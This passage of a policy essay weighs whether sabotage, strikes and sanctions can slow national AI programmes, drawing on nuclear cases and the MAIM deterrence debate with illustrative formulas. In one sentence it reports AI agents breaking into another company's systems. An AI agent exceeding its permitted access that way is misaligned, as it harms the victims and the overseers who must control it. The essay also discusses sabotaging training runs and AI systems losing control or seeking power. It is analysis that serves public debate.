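In June 2025 President Trump said the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment plants. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* reported that satellite images in July 2026 showed no restoration at Natanz, Fordow or Isfahan, but that Iran was repairing two other sites. By November analysts had seen work on tunnel entrances near Fordow, according to Eurasia Review's *Will The Iranian Regime Survive?* (2026). Ephraim Asculai, an Israeli specialist quoted in Cohen's *The threat from Isfahan* (2026), thinks the strikes delayed the programme significantly but left Iran able to rebuild it.

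The delay depends on what Iran is trying to do. Resuming large-scale uranium enrichment could take years, because Iran would have to replace thousands of centrifuges and the plants that held them. To make a few bombs, it may need only the uranium it already had and a small hidden plant for the last stage of enrichment. ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that the remaining stock might be enough for up to ten bombs after further processing. The strikes may have buried or destroyed some of it, but inspectors could not check.

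Iran is also building a large complex inside a mountain at Behjatabad, between Isfahan and Natanz. Work began in December 2025, six months after the first strikes. The Institute for Science and International Security does not know what the complex is for, but thinks it may be meant for missiles or other major weapons and has not ruled out a nuclear use. Gulf News' *Iran's mysterious underground complex* (2026) notes that no evidence links the site to the missing uranium. Every such site now adds to the uncertainty, whereas before the strikes the IAEA could have asked to visit and might have received an answer.

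Iran has not left the NPT or announced that it is building a bomb, so the strikes have not produced the open race for a weapon that some critics predicted. Iraq also stayed in the treaty and did not race openly, but it let inspectors see the ruins, while Iran keeps them away.

### Libya gives up its programme

Libya is the only one of the four that gave up its programme by agreement. Long-standing American sanctions, and UN sanctions imposed from 1992 for the Lockerbie airliner bombing, had isolated its economy. In March 2003 Libya secretly approached Britain and the United States. That October, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. In December it promised to verifiably eliminate its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its long-range missiles. *Counterforce Revisited* cites this decision as having reduced the threats facing American planners. Foreign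 teams removed the equipment, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004.

Sanctions alone probably did not cause this. The United States had just invaded Iraq, the intercepted ship showed that Western agencies knew about Libya's suppliers, and the programme was far from producing a bomb. But the United States and its partners could offer to lift sanctions in return. Miller (2019) argues that sanctions will remain useful in nuclear bargaining only if relief is prompt and meaningful, and that a government may also need to lift sanctions imposed for other reasons. The American chip controls are a difficult case by this standard because Washington has never clearly said what China would have to do to get them lifted.

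Libya's example became less attractive in 2011, when NATO aircraft supported a rebellion that overthrew and killed Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea has since cited his fate as a reason to keep its nuclear weapons. A government asked to give up a military capability has to consider how the other side will behave afterwards.

### What larger samples show about attacks

Four cases are too few to show how often attacks work. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2009; published as a journal article in 2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps compiled every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to attack when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not reliably deter them. The study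 does not explain whether the attacks delay a bomb.

Among 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, those in peacetime delayed programmes somewhat. Those in wartime had less effect because they often missed or because the attacker did not know where the important sites were. In a study of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, Reiter concludes that preventive attacks generally fail to delay their spread and that diplomacy has had moderate success.

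The attacks that worked came well before the target was close to a weapon, when the evidence of danger was weakest. AI chip factories present the same problem, because they are the best targets before a programme has the chips it needs.

Repeated attacks on a chokepoint can achieve more than a single raid. During the Second World War, the Allies targeted a plant in occupied Norway because Germany's nuclear programme needed its heavy water. British commandos failed to destroy it in 1942. Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs in November 1943 but set production back by only a few months. Germany then tried to move the remaining heavy water and equipment, and saboteurs sank the ferry carrying them in 1944. The Allies could keep attacking because they were already at war with Germany.

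The sample is also biased, because governments choose their targets. Israel attacked Iraq and Syria when each had one main site. The United States considered bombing China in the early 1960s and North Korea in 1994, but held back partly because of the military risks. India planned strikes on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s and called them off. China, North Korea and Pakistan all later tested nuclear weapons. If their programmes were harder to stop than those of Iraq and Syria, the attacks that took place overstate how well bombing would have worked against them. There is also a bias in the other direction, because attackers choose governments they fear, and these may be unusually determined to rebuild.

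### Why sanctions look worse than they are

Evidence on sanctions has a similar selection problem. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) combined statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 with a new data set of American sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Since the late 1970s, when the American threat of sanctions became credible, sanctions have failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting them. Governments that depended on the United States for trade or protection had too much to lose, so the regimes that went ahead were mostly isolated ones, on which sanctions had little effect.

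If d is the share of interested states that the threat deters, and s the share of the rest that sanctions later stop, the total share prevented is

P = d + (1 − d) × s

In an invented example, 20 governments want a bomb and the threat of sanctions deters 15 of them. The other five start programmes, and sanctions stop one. Counting only the programmes gives a success rate of 20 percent, but the policy has prevented 16 of the 20 bombs, or 80 percent. In practice, the number of governments deterred is hard to measure, because a deterred government rarely says what it would otherwise have done.

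Reviewers of Miller's later book largely accepted this argument. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), Julia Macdonald points out that exporters began jointly restricting nuclear supplies in the mid-1970s, which makes the effect of American sanctions hard to isolate. Andrew Coe adds that the Soviet Union was also working to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The deterrent effect may therefore have required the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate.

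For AI, this finding suggests that sanctions would work better on countries that have not yet started a frontier programme than on those that have. The United States and China already have frontier programmes, and nuclear sanctions failed to stop programmes that were already under way. A country that relies on American chips and cloud services might well decide against starting a programme if it would mean losing both. Unlike the sanctions Miller studied, which were meant to change a government's mind, chip controls remove an input, so they can slow a programme even if the government never gives in.

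### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The nuclear cases are most useful as evidence about inspection. Iraq moved its work out of the inspectors' sight after an attack on an inspected site, and Iran shut the inspectors out. Both had security reasons that would apply equally to a data centre. AI and nuclear programmes are also similar in their dependence on foreign suppliers. A covert AI programme that cannot replace its chips resembles Syria's nuclear programme after the strike on al-Kibar. China, which has experienced engineers but no EUV scanners of its own, is closer to Iraq in 1981, though far richer.

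But AI chips lose their value much faster than uranium. Iran's 440 kilograms of uranium, if they survived, are as useful for a bomb now as they were in June 2025. If world compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate used earlier, a hidden stock of AI chips with no additions would have fallen to about a quarter of its original share over the same 18 months. That helps outside powers that mainly fear being overtaken. However, a hidden site with 100,000 H100s could still complete 18 training runs of 10²⁶ operations in that time.

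In both nuclear and AI programmes, scientists keep their knowledge after an attack, as Jafar did after the strike on Osirak. But nuclear knowledge is of limited use without enriched uranium or plutonium, and each bomb needs its own supply. The owner of a trained AI model can copy it in hours and run it wherever there are suitable chips. An attack on the training site is therefore too late if the programme has already finished the model its rivals feared.

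AI programmes are also funded differently from nuclear weapons programmes, which earn nothing. Iraq had to keep paying for its 7,000 scientists, but an AI developer sells its models, so customers and investors may pay to rebuild what an attacker destroys. A halt would also take services away from many people outside the dispute, which makes it harder for a government to agree to one.

However, commercial work can make a programme easier to watch and to pressure. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found that states with nuclear power programmes were more likely to have a parallel weapons effort detected and stood to lose more from sanctions. AI companies with foreign customers and investors are similarly exposed. But a power station is not a weapon, whereas the same AI model may serve both customers and an army, so inspectors could not separate civilian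 from military work simply by finding a second facility.

The biggest difference for inspectors is that AI work leaves nothing like fissile material behind. Inspectors found uranium at al-Kibar after Syria had bulldozed the site, and in Iran they at least know how much enriched uranium is missing. If inspectors returned to a data centre after 18 months, they could count the chips and compare serial numbers. But if the owner had erased the logs and moved the weights elsewhere, they could not tell from the chips what had been trained on them.

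## How is an interrupted AI programme likely to behave?

The owner of an interrupted programme will usually first replace what it lost, as Chinese developers did with smuggled, rented and domestic chips. What it does next depends on whether it knows who caused the loss, whether it expects more attacks and what it would gain by conceding. Evidence from AI covers only some of the possible responses, and for the rest the best guide is the history of nuclear programmes or reasoning alone.

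| Response | Conditions that favour it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | The forbidden work is cheap to give up, and the owner expects the pressure to end | Nuclear analogy (Libya) |
| Bargain | Each side can hurt the other and has something to trade | AI (the US–China truce over export controls and minerals) |
| Harden and disperse | The owner has money and time, and expects another attack | AI (the UAE's plans after the Gulf strikes) |
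| Bring laboratories under state control | The government thinks the work vital and the companies unable to protect it | Reasoning only |
| Go covert | Small sites are enough, chips are hard to trace, and openness brings no safety | Nuclear analogy (Iraq, Iran); in AI, only hidden chip purchases |
| Speed up | The owner has spare resources and believes a lead would protect it | Weak AI evidence (China's push for its own chips); nuclear analogy (Iran's 60 percent enrichment) |
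| Cut safety work | A rival is close, and safety work competes for scarce chips and staff | Reasoning only |
| Retaliate | The owner knows who attacked, can hurt them and can bear the reply | AI for sanctions (China's mineral restrictions); none for attacks on frontier laboratories |

An owner can combine these, for example by negotiating in public while moving chips to an undeclared site.

Hardening is the easiest response to predict, because it makes sense whatever the attacker wants. After a cyberattack, a developer can disconnect its training clusters from outside networks, divide its researchers into separate teams and screen its staff more closely. These steps slow research but leave the attacker fewer ways in. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask whether repeated sabotage is possible, since defences might improve until no method works. They also raise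 the idea of an early international ban on data centres in bunkers or on submarines, but an owner whose data centres have just been attacked is unlikely to agree to one. A bunker protects permitted work and hides forbidden work equally well, so a purely defensive move can look to outsiders like preparation for cheating.

A government might take over private laboratories after an attack because only a government can provide air defences and order companies to pool their chips. But the takeover could create new weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a proposed American project that would gather chips and top researchers at a desert compound. Satellites could easily observe the compound, and a rival could strike it first. Many of the researchers would also have to be Chinese nationals, and stricter security after an attack might well exclude them. The government could avoid creating a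 single target by leaving the chips where they are and controlling only their use.

A programme that has lost half its chips can speed up only by getting chips elsewhere or dropping other work, such as safety research. Hendrycks and colleagues think that officials who regard losing to a rival as unacceptable might tolerate a risk of 10 percent or more of losing control of an AI system. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere. An attack could make officials more willing to accept the higher risk by convincing them that the rival is an enemy. But no developer is known to have cut safety work for this reason. OpenAI did the opposite after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, although it had no attacker to fear.

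### When the owner sees only poor results

An owner that doesn't know about an attack can't retaliate or bargain over it, and will treat the poor results as a technical problem. It may look for bugs, replace the people in charge, buy more chips or abandon a good method. Abandoning the method could delay the programme more than the sabotage did, while the extra chips could leave it stronger once the sabotage stops. There is no public example from an AI developer. The closest case is Fast16, and nobody knows how Iran's engineers reacted to the false results it produced.

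How soon an owner should suspect sabotage depends on how often training runs disappoint anyway. Let s be the chance, before any results come in, that someone is sabotaging the programme. If a sabotaged run disappoints with probability b and an ordinary one with probability a, the chance of sabotage after k poor runs in a row is

P = s·bᵏ / (s·bᵏ + (1 − s)·aᵏ)

Suppose the prior chance of sabotage (s) is 2 percent, and the chance of a poor run is 80 percent with sabotage (b) and 20 percent without it (a). After one poor run, the chance of sabotage is only about 8 percent, so the owner is right to look for a bug first. After three poor runs, it is 57 percent. In practice it would be lower, because successive runs share methods and data, so one bad idea can spoil all three.

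Public threats make an owner quicker to suspect sabotage. If a rival has announced that it will sabotage dangerous projects, the owner might put s, the prior probability of sabotage, at 20 percent. A single poor run would then raise its estimate to 50 percent, and it could retaliate when the actual cause was a software bug.

Hidden sabotage also gives the owner no reason to change its policy, because it comes with no demand. An attacker that only wants delay does best to stay hidden, but an attacker that wants the owner to accept limits has to make itself known.

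### Firms and governments

A private developer can repair its sites, as Amazon is doing in the Gulf, or look for chips elsewhere, as Moonshot did in Europe. It can also ask its government for help, or stop. Few companies could retaliate against a state. A firm loses revenue throughout an outage, and its investors and insurers can leave, so a moderate threat may be enough to change its plans.

A government can bear losses for longer than a company can, and can make others share them. Its aims may also differ from those of its companies, as when Beijing held back the H200 chips that Chinese firms wanted. So even if a foreign state persuades a laboratory to accept limits, the laboratory's own government may not let it comply. A government may also agree to limits that its companies try to evade.

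The evidence for these differences comes from a handful of cases, most involving sanctions. Barnett and Scher list as open questions whether states have sabotaged private companies before and how differently export controls affect companies and armed forces. A government is most likely to treat an attack on a company as an attack on the country if its army uses the company's models.

### Staying open or hiding

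Suppose that an owner must choose between a monitored programme that keeps to agreed limits and a hidden one that breaks them. Let p be the chance that an attacker finds and hits the hidden programme, and q the chance that it hits the open one even though the owner complies. An attack costs the owner L, and hiding brings a gain of G, such as a faster route to a forbidden capability. The owner expects to lose qL if it stays open, and pL − G if it hides. It therefore stays open if

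(p − q)L > G

The table uses invented values, with G at 30 throughout.

| Situation | p | q | L | (p − q)L | Owner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner trusts the attacker's restraint | 50% | 5% | 100 | 45 | Stay open |
| The owner doubts it | 50% | 25% | 100 | 25 | Hide |
| The owner doubts it, but an attack would do twice the damage | 50% | 25% | 200 | 50 | Stay open |
| The bigger threat makes the owner doubt it even more | 50% | 40% | 200 | 20 | Hide |
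| The owner trusts the attacker's restraint, but hidden sites are harder to find | 30% | 5% | 100 | 25 | Hide |

Cutting q by ten percentage points has the same effect as raising p by ten. As training needs fewer chips and hidden sites become harder to find, making a believable promise to leave compliant programmes alone may be easier than improving searches.

The promise to spare compliant programmes has to last, because even a 5 percent annual risk to each one adds up to 23 percent over five years. If the chance of being caught while hiding were 50 percent over the same period, the owner would hide. An election in the attacking country in that time could also change the risk to compliant programmes overnight.

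Monitoring can also make an attack more damaging, because inspectors learn where the equipment is. If an attack would inflict a loss of 150 on an open programme but only 100 on a hidden one, the owner in the first row would stay open only while q was below about 13 percent. The danger from openness can also grow without new inspections. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that a monitored state has to consider what its rival's future AI systems could infer from data already handed over.

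How much a country gains by hiding its AI programme depends on what the rules forbid. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China could continue large training runs if they declared them and let each other monitor them. This would remove much of the reason to hide, since each country could do the same work openly. But it would not attract a leader who expected even a short secret lead to become permanent.

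The inequality leaves out some intermediate options. An owner can declare most of its chips and hide a few, or stay open but restrict what inspectors see. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspections. Daley warns of a cycle in which fear of spying limits access, limited access leaves doubts, and the doubts lead to demands for more access.

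An owner can also expel the inspectors before it breaks the rules. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this alerts the rival at once, whereas secret cheating might go unnoticed for some time, but the rival would then have to attack without the inspectors' information. An expulsion may therefore be a sign that the owner fears an attack, and a rival that responds by attacking would confirm that fear.

### Why a threat needs a promise

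The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a gunman who will shoot no matter what his victim does gives the victim no reason to obey. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, cites this point and adds that an unconditional threat may provoke the act it was meant to prevent. In the inequality, such a threat makes q equal to p, so the owner hides if hiding brings any gain.

Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, developed the idea through the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. He calls the underlying problem the assurance dilemma. Steps that make a state's threat more believable also make its promise of restraint less believable. Bombers on permanent alert near a rival's data centres show that the threat is serious, but they also make an unprovoked attack easier. In the fourth row of the table, for example, the attacker has doubled the damage it can do,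 yet an owner that would have stayed open under the smaller threat in the first row now hides.

Threats by strong states often fail. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Pauly's book on coercion, puts the historical success rate of American threats at 18 to 31 percent, depending on how researchers count. These figures probably miss some successes, because they don't include states that gave way before anyone threatened them. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that powerful states need a reputation for restraint. Its evidence is a survey experiment on how Americans responded to an imaginary dispute with China, which is only indirect evidence about how governments behave.

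Pauly gives several reasons why a target may expect punishment even if it complies. One is that the same punishment may be used to enforce several demands. South Africa refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s partly because it expected sanctions over apartheid to continue anyway. A Chinese laboratory that stopped distilling American models would still face the chip controls. Washington could give it more reason to stop by imposing a separate penalty for distillation and lifting it once the distillation stopped.

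Another reason is that someone else may attack. Pauly argues that Iran accepted limits in 2015 only after Israel had decided against air strikes for the time being. An American promise to spare a Chinese data centre would similarly be worth less if an ally could strike it or Congress could impose new sanctions.

A target may also fear that an honest declaration will reveal past cheating. Iraq's admissions in the 1990s matched what it believed others already knew. Saddam Hussein eventually told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he saw no way to end the sanctions. Before Libya gave up its programme, the United States and Britain privately shared intelligence to show how much they already knew. A government that wanted a rival to declare its hidden chips could likewise privately share a list of the sites it had found and promise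 not to punish a declaration made by a certain date.

It is harder for a state to promise to lift sanctions than to promise not to use force. Sanctions are usually in place during the talks, so the sanctioning state has to act to lift them, whereas a state threatening force only has to hold back. Between 2009 and 2019, the US Treasury's sanctions office added twice as many names to its lists as it removed, according to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Pauly's book.

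The same chapter gives an example of how an embargo without a way out can end. In 1941 the United States restricted the oil exports that made up about 80 percent of Japan's supply. Japan offered concessions in August and September, but President Roosevelt responded with further conditions, then added ten more demands on 26 November. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and chose war. Pauly accepts that no theory of coercion can fully explain the decision of a fanatical, militaristic government. An army also needs oil to fight, but not new AI chips, so a chip embargo puts less pressure on a government to strike quickly.

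A state's promise not to attack is most believable if compliance removes its motive for attacking. A state that fears one particular training run has little reason to bomb a site after inspectors confirm that the chips are off, but one that fears its rival's growing power still has a reason, because the rival keeps its chips, staff and methods. The programme's owner therefore has to judge which fear lies behind the threat.

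### Is time won by force useful for safety?

The 2026 strike simulation argues that bombing gains only poor-quality time. The victim would move its best work into hardened sites under military or intelligence control and concentrate on capabilities that could defeat the attacker. If it still won the race, it would have less reason to treat the attacker generously. The attacker might use the pause to impose inspections, but a government that accepted inspectors only under threat would have a strong motive to deceive them.

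The reply is that even a bad delay gives researchers time to learn how to control AI systems and governments time to talk. Barnett and Scher count slower development as an advantage of a world in which states threaten to sabotage one another's AI programmes. They rate the danger of losing control of AI as medium in that world, high in a race led by an American government project, and low under an agreed halt. They also rate the danger of war as high in the world with sabotage threats. These ratings are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, who favour the halt.

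Much of the dispute is about how fast safety research would continue after an attack. Suppose that a dangerous capability is T months away and an attack delays it by D months. If safety research then runs at a fraction r of its earlier pace, more of it gets done before the danger arrives only if

r > T / (T + D)

The formula used earlier for strikes on data centres implies that destroying 90 percent of a fast-growing programme's chips a year before it reaches its goal delays it by about four months. For the attack to help, safety research would have to keep 75 percent of its pace, despite the loss of most of the chips the programme's safety researchers were using. An attack on chip factories that caused a three-year delay would help if safety research kept just over a quarter of its pace, and it would leave existing chips in place, as would supply controls. Researchers elsewhere could keep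 working after either kind of attack, although they might lose access to the models they most needed to study.

It also matters which side the attack delays. Suppose the leading programme is seven months ahead, roughly the American lead over China in models. It could stop for seven months to make its systems safer without losing first place. An attack that delayed the leader by five months would cut its lead to two months, while the same delay to its rival would extend the lead to twelve. A leader that doesn't know the size of its lead may not dare to use any of it. It may also have a closer competitor at home, as American developers do, so we can't assume that they use the time gained from chip controls on China to make their systems safer.

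Whether governments would use the time for talks seems to depend partly on the method of interruption. The United States and China agreed to an AI dialogue despite the threat of sanctions against Moonshot. Iran, however, was still keeping inspectors out of its bombed sites more than a year after the first strikes, even though it had an interim deal with the United States.

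## Can the threat of sabotage restrain AI development?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in March 2025, relies on the threat of sabotage to keep any government from seeking superintelligence alone. The case for it rests on four premises:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could overpower all the others, and one that lost control of it would endanger them too.
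2. Rivals can see such a project coming in time to act.
3. They can disable it at a cost they are willing to bear.
4. Both sides know all this.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), separates two conclusions that people often confuse. One is a prediction that Chinese threats or attacks will stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The other is a recommendation that both countries raise their AI capabilities slowly together, with the threat of sabotage still in place. Someone could accept that states will sabotage one another and still reject the recommendation, for example because they think it is better to protect data centres than to keep them vulnerable.

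### The escalation ladder

MAIM's authors want states to start with mild interference and move to harsher steps only if the rival carries on.

| Step | Example | What the target learns |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Stealing reports on a rival's training runs | Nothing, unless it catches the spies |
| Covert sabotage | Degrading a training run | Nothing, as long as it blames a software fault |
| Open cyberattack | Shutting down a cluster | The attacker objects and has access |
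| Physical attack | Firing missiles at data centres | The attacker will risk a war |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking assets unrelated to AI | The attacker wants to punish the country as well as stop the project |

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours a halt to frontier AI development, argues that starting with mild steps gives the target several chances to back down and lets the attacker find out which methods work. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to MAIM's critics, add that early steps show growing discomfort and a willingness to go further. But the two mildest steps can't show either while they stay secret, and the attacker would probably lose its access by revealing them.

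Hendrycks and Khoja also want rivals to discuss which activities would provoke an attack, let each other inspect AI projects, and avoid hardening their own projects in ways that look like preparation for a bid. The original proposal would put data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer civilians. A comment under a critical article, apparently by one of the paper's authors, suggests that states might agree to keep their compute in a few large sites even after the technology no longer required it, so that each could still disable the other's project.

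The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a precedent for deliberately staying vulnerable. It limited American and Soviet defences that might have undermined nuclear deterrence. Barnett and Scher ask what the "palatable and viable version" of putting bombs under each other's data centres would be. They also point out that security would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival governments to watch the project and sabotage it. A developer would struggle to keep its security at that level, because many measures that keep criminals out also make spying harder.

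### Would a rival's superintelligence threaten a state's survival?

Hendrycks and Khoja expect the danger to come from an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously. A state with vast numbers of automated scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone else, and might find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Hendrycks and Khoja say that rivals would have little reason to trust its promises not to do so, and that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by American ones.

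Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that the gap between countries would become so large. China was only about six months behind when they wrote, it could probably steal an American model, and nuclear powers could protect their weapons well enough to retaliate.

The reply is that a short lead in time can become a long lead in capability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has discussed AI doing a decade's research in a year. At that rate, a country with a seven-month lead would make almost six years' worth of progress at the old pace before its rival started to accelerate. This assumes that recursive self-improvement works as its advocates expect and that the rival doesn't steal the results.

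*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that rapid recursive self-improvement would make it less likely that anyone stayed in control of the resulting systems. This weakens the case for trying to win the race to AGI, but not the motive for sabotage, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten the winner's allies as well as its enemies.

A government's fear matters more here than whether the fear is justified. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that leaders would be confident enough about such an unfamiliar danger to risk a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks even when much less is at stake. That is a good reason to expect activity at the lowest levels of escalation, but it is weak evidence about whether a president would order a missile strike.

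### Can rivals see a bid coming?

A red line is an act that a state says will trigger its response. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that programmes could approach this line gradually. Each new model takes over a little more of the researchers' work, so a rival may never be able to say on a given day that the line has been crossed. Training a model for ordinary programming also makes it better at AI research, and its owner can improve it further after training, using methods whose effects even the owner cannot fully predict.

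Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals can count chips and data centres more easily than they can detect a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because the company had developed it with much less infrastructure than comparable American models. Rivals could also overestimate a programme. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack.

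Arnold thinks that China can watch its rival more easily, because security at American laboratories is lax and Chinese counterintelligence faces fewer legal limits. Either side could also publish false information to make its progress look slower than it is.

Even good intelligence may come too late. Barnett and Scher say the regime works only if states can detect and respond to dangerous work faster than any of them can break out. Suppose a state takes three months on average to find firm evidence of a recursion, with the same chance of finding it each month, and then needs one month to act. If the recursion takes nine months to produce superintelligence, the state has a 93 percent chance of finding the evidence in time. If it takes six weeks, the chance is 15 percent, and if it takes less than a month, even immediate detection is too late. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have the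 recursion taking months to years, but MIRI notes that others think it could be too fast for anyone to respond.

If recursion proves too fast to serve as a red line, Hendrycks and Khoja would use inspections to enforce an earlier one. MIRI wants to draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Outsiders can see these more easily, but limiting them would delay useful AI. The United States and China already have large data centres and frontier models, so the limit would have to be above present levels or require them to dismantle equipment. Barnett and Scher add that countries might have to delete AI systems that can automate AI research, and that verifying this looks difficult.

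### How sure does a state need to be?

Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the limit lies. But this example also counts against MAIM, because if a vague threat has protected the American power grid, a similar one might protect American data centres from the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

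A simple calculation shows when an attack would seem worthwhile. Let S be what a state would lose if its rival's project succeeded, p the chance that an attack would prevent this, and E the expected cost of the attack, including retaliation. The state gains by attacking if it puts the probability that the rival is about to succeed above

q = E / (p × S)

The table uses invented values, with S at 100.

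| Attack | p | E | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap sabotage that often works | 50% | 5 | 10% |
| Cheap sabotage that rarely works | 5% | 5 | 100% |
| Strike with limited retaliation | 60% | 30 | 50% |
| Strike with a serious risk of nuclear war | 60% | 70 | Never worthwhile |

In the first row, a state would attack on a 10 percent suspicion, even though nine out of ten such suspicions would be false. In the last row, it would not attack even if it were certain, so a rival could ignore the threat. Raising S makes an attack worthwhile on weaker evidence in every row, so the premise that makes MAIM's threat believable also makes false alarms more dangerous.

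Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could cause premature attacks, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. That is fair if states would build the means of sabotage anyway. But if a government builds them because of MAIM, the policy has made attacks easier and more likely to work, so the government needs less evidence to justify one.

Arnold also fears that each side would rush to attack first because it expected the other to. This pressure is probably weaker than in a nuclear crisis, because bombing a rival's data centres would leave most of its missiles and many of its hackers able to strike back.

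### Can sabotage stop a determined rival?

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), under which neither nuclear superpower could attack without suffering devastating retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make MAD work. For example, a nuclear launch is unmistakable, the victim usually knows who is responsible, and enough of the victim's weapons will survive to hit back. They find that MAIM clearly lacks four of these conditions and that the other three are doubtful.

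Hendrycks and Khoja reject this comparison, arguing that MAIM works by stopping a project before it succeeds and does not need retaliation. The threat can deter even if the victim could never prove who attacked. They compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

Iran is a better comparison than MAD, but a less encouraging one. It responded to sabotage by enriching further and to air strikes by shutting inspectors out. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

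Sabotage also seems more likely to slow a project than to end it. In the strike simulation, the delay was about one to five years. MIRI reaches the same conclusion from war games in which the United States and China secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both countries progressed more slowly, but sabotage did not halt AI development in any of the games observed, which MIRI acknowledges is a small sample.

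In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) questioned whether even a believable threat would deter a state from developing AI. They argued that a state that halts its own AI development bears "essentially the same costs" (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja) as one that suffers an attack, because it loses the programme either way, so it might as well go ahead and hope that the attack fails.

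Let V be the value of reaching superintelligence first and K the extra damage from an attack, beyond the loss of the programme. Let B be the value of the AI work that the rival would leave alone if the owner stayed within limits. The threat deters only if the chance of a successful attack is at least

a = (V − B) / (V + K)

With V at 100, this gives the following results.

| Value of permitted work (B) | Extra damage (K) | Chance of successful attack needed to deter |
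|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0 | 10 | 91% |
| 0 | 100 | 50% |
| 60 | 10 | 36% |

The first row shows the RAND argument. An attacker can deter more strongly by threatening more damage, as in the third row, but this means moving from deterrence by denial (making the project fail) to deterrence by punishment (making the country suffer). MIRI thinks MAIM would probably need punishment to work, and warns that punishment carries a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

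The last row is a better answer, and it fits the part of MAIM that threatens only the riskiest methods, such as a recursion. An owner that can keep its chips, customers and ordinary research has much to lose by breaking the limits. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such a threat would steer a rival towards less risky methods even if the rival never gave up the goal. However, the owner has to believe that its permitted work is safe from attack, which raises the assurance dilemma again. Permitted research also brings the owner closer to the forbidden kind.

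The threat may not be equally strong on both sides. The trailing country has the most reason to sabotage the leader, but in the strike simulation China trailed and was much less able to carry out sabotage by force. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

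### What happens if defences improve?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect AI to make frontier projects harder to sabotage. A developer could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix flaws in its software, and better surveillance and guards could keep intruders out of its buildings. If the covert methods and cyberattacks stopped working, only the threat of missiles would remain. In one scenario they describe, a country starts to hide its most advanced work, its rival wrongly concludes that the work is in a particular data centre, and the rival's missile strike starts a nuclear war.

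Defences will probably improve unevenly, so cyberattacks on power and cooling controls may remain possible after tampering with training no longer is. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that cyberattacks have rarely had a major effect, even in wars between states with strong cyber forces. Cyberattacks, the middle of the escalation ladder, may therefore already be weaker than MAIM requires.

They don't reject deterrence outright, because it could buy time for safety research and talks, and because an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war. They cannot tell which risk is greater. They also warn that countries under constant threat might train AI systems to defeat an enemy, which could encourage the systems to seek power. In their view, deterrence can only be temporary because better algorithms and chips will eventually make large data centres unnecessary.

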